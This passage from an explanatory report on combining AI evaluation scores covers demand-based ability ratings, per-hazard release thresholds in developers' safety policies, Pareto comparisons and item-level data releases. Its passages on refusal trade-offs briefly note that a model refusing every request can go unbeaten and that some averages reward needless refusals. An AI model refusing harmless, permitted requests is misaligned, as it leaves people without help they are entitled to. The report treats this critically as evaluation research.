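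Comparing abilities with demands can also explain puzzling differences between a model's scores. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks described as tests of reasoning. The average, 56%, is of little use for predicting any of them. The model's ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical items on the easiest benchmark, GSM8K, require only levels 2 and 1 respectively, while those on the hardest, OlymMATH Hard, require about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA, where the model scored 59.1%, requires less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH set but much more scientific knowledge.

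The ratings also suggest that the labels on published components can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues counted a benchmark as measuring an ability if its items covered a wide enough range of demands on that ability. By this standard, nine of the 14 benchmarks in the ADeLe Team's summary measured none of the abilities their makers claimed. For example, civil service exam questions that were supposed to test logical reasoning varied more in how much applied and social science they required.

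Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings predict results by training a simple classifier for each of 15 models, using only each item's demand ratings. Given a random item that the model passed and a random item that it failed, the classifier gave the passed item a higher predicted chance of success with probability 0.84 for familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the full text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks, slightly worse on new tasks (0.79) and much worse on new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average accuracy would give 0.5, the same as guessing, because every item would get the same prediction.

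GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people, although all five were authors of the paper. The team also removed about 12% of the remaining items because two judge models couldn't agree confidently on whether an answer was right, so predictions may be less accurate for open-ended work. Few items reach level 5, so ability estimates above 5 are extrapolations. This was already a problem for OpenAI's o1 and is a bigger one for the much stronger current models.

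For safety, the main limitation is that version 1.0 has no scales for what a model is inclined to do. It could help show whether a model knows enough chemistry to be dangerous, but not whether it would refuse to use that knowledge. Zhou and colleagues invite others to add such scales.

### A separate limit for each hazard

A company deciding whether to release a model can set a limit for each hazard and require the model to meet them all, instead of adding the hazards up. If the limit is a safety score of at least 60 on every hazard, model B passes and model A fails, however much model A improves on fraud or cyberattacks.

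Many developers' safety policies have this structure. By December 2025, 12 developers had published such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for extra precautions. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI then requires strong safeguards before release, even if the model has little hacking ability.

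Even within a single hazard, a strong safeguard can still make up for a dangerous ability, which is the purpose of these policies. Some risk-level definitions also combine ability and safeguards from the start. Microsoft's lowest risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes both models that don't respond to questions about them and models that respond only with public information. A highly capable model that refuses and a weak one that tries to help could therefore have the same level.

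Limits also make small errors matter. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a company that becomes concerned if a model gets more than 25% on a test of dangerous knowledge. Under a strict limit, a score of 24.9% passes and 25.1% fails, though few people would call the first harmless and the second risky. If the test had 22 items, a model with a true rate of 35% would score below the limit about one time in six. A lower limit would catch more dangerous models but also raise more false alarms, which add up across hazards. With ten hazards and an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a safe model has a 40% chance of failing at least one.

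A set of limits also can't rank the models that pass. If one model scores 61 on every hazard and another scores 99, both pass.

### Comparing profiles without weights

A Pareto comparison ranks one model above another only if the first is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. A model that ranks higher this way also ranks higher under any weighted average with positive weights, so the result doesn't depend on the evaluator's choice of weights.

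Comparing two models component by component often doesn't produce a ranking, however. If model A is better than model B on two hazards and worse on the third, neither ranks above the other. This happens more often as the number of components grows. If each component were equally likely to favour either model, independently of the others, one model would be ahead on every component 25% of the time with three components, but only 0.2% of the time with ten.

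Noise can also prevent a clear ranking. In the HELM Safety results above, Grok 4.3 scored higher than Mistral Large 3 on four of the five benchmarks, including 0.91 to 0.47 on HarmBench. But Mistral scored 0.01 higher on Anthropic Red Team, so a strict Pareto comparison can't rank them. Evaluators can ignore differences smaller than the margin of error, as long as they set the margin before the results are in.

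The method suits the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Suppose one model beats another only if it does at least as well on both pass rates and better on one. A model then beats its earlier version if it gets better at telling the two kinds of request apart, but not if it only becomes stricter. A model that refuses everything can be beaten only by another that also refuses every harmful request, so being unbeaten is little evidence that a model is good.

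### Publishing the answers

Releasing the graded answers to individual items preserves more information than any other method in this section. Those answers can also show that a component doesn't measure what its name suggests.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example from bAbI, a set of simple logic puzzles about which animals are afraid of which. The researchers grouped about 1,000 items according to which models passed them. The groups largely corresponded to which animal was the correct answer. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Models therefore seem to have differed partly in which animal they tended to name, which the total score did not show.

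The paper also answers two objections. The first is that published questions end up in training data. For this, the paper suggests keeping some items private, giving access only to verified researchers or delaying publication. The second is the extra work. Evaluators already have the models' answers, so they don't need to rerun the tests, but someone has to convert the files, check them and maintain the archive.

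Answers to safety tests may include working instructions for causing harm, so publishing them can be dangerous. An evaluator could publish only the hazard and grade for each item, but outsiders then couldn't regrade the answers.

Public archives are growing quickly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* lists 92.1 million responses from 781 AI systems to 8.4 million items. These cover only about 1.4% of possible system-item pairs, so comparing models across benchmarks will often still require a statistical method that can handle missing responses.

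### When a total is still worth reporting

Totals remain useful even when the components are public. They are more precise than component scores. In the HarmBench example, the error was 2.4 points for the total and 10 for a single subject. A buyer choosing one contractor from twelve component scores also has to combine them somehow, and a published formula at least lets other people see and criticise the weights.

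The method for calculating the total matters most when results are missing. If models take different tests, a plain average favours those that skipped the hard ones. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found in simulations that plain averages can fail badly when many results are missing and items vary widely in difficulty. It recommends publishing a ranking based on item response theory alongside the average, but says this approach still needs testing on real data.

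Researchers have proposed several conditions for reporting a total score. The professional standards for educational and psychological tests call for evidence about a test's internal structure when people treat its total as a meaningful summary of ability. For AI, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators start with the claim they want a score to support and then ask what evidence that claim needs. This matters because, as Bean and colleagues (2025) show, a benchmark's stated aim can match what a user wants to know while its items measure something else.

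Fonseca Rivera and colleagues want evaluators to report abilities separately when the data show that they differ, to justify the weights in any total score, and to check whether each new benchmark adds anything.

Some researchers want the components of an average to rise and fall together across models. They tested whether this matters by estimating averages of several benchmarks from 25 adaptively chosen items. For the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the estimated ranking of models had a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking from the full benchmarks. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raised the score, the correlation rose to 0.96.

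Consistency isn't a sufficient condition, though, because the reversed average rewards needless refusals. A safety evaluator would be better off with two separate scores.

Consistency matters when readers take a total as a measure of one underlying ability, but the components can be unrelated if the total is a sum of costs. A bank could add its expected losses from fraud and cyberattacks because both are in dollars. Adding the risk of a biological attack would require someone to decide how many dollars of fraud are as bad as one attack. The evaluator should state that exchange rate next to the total.
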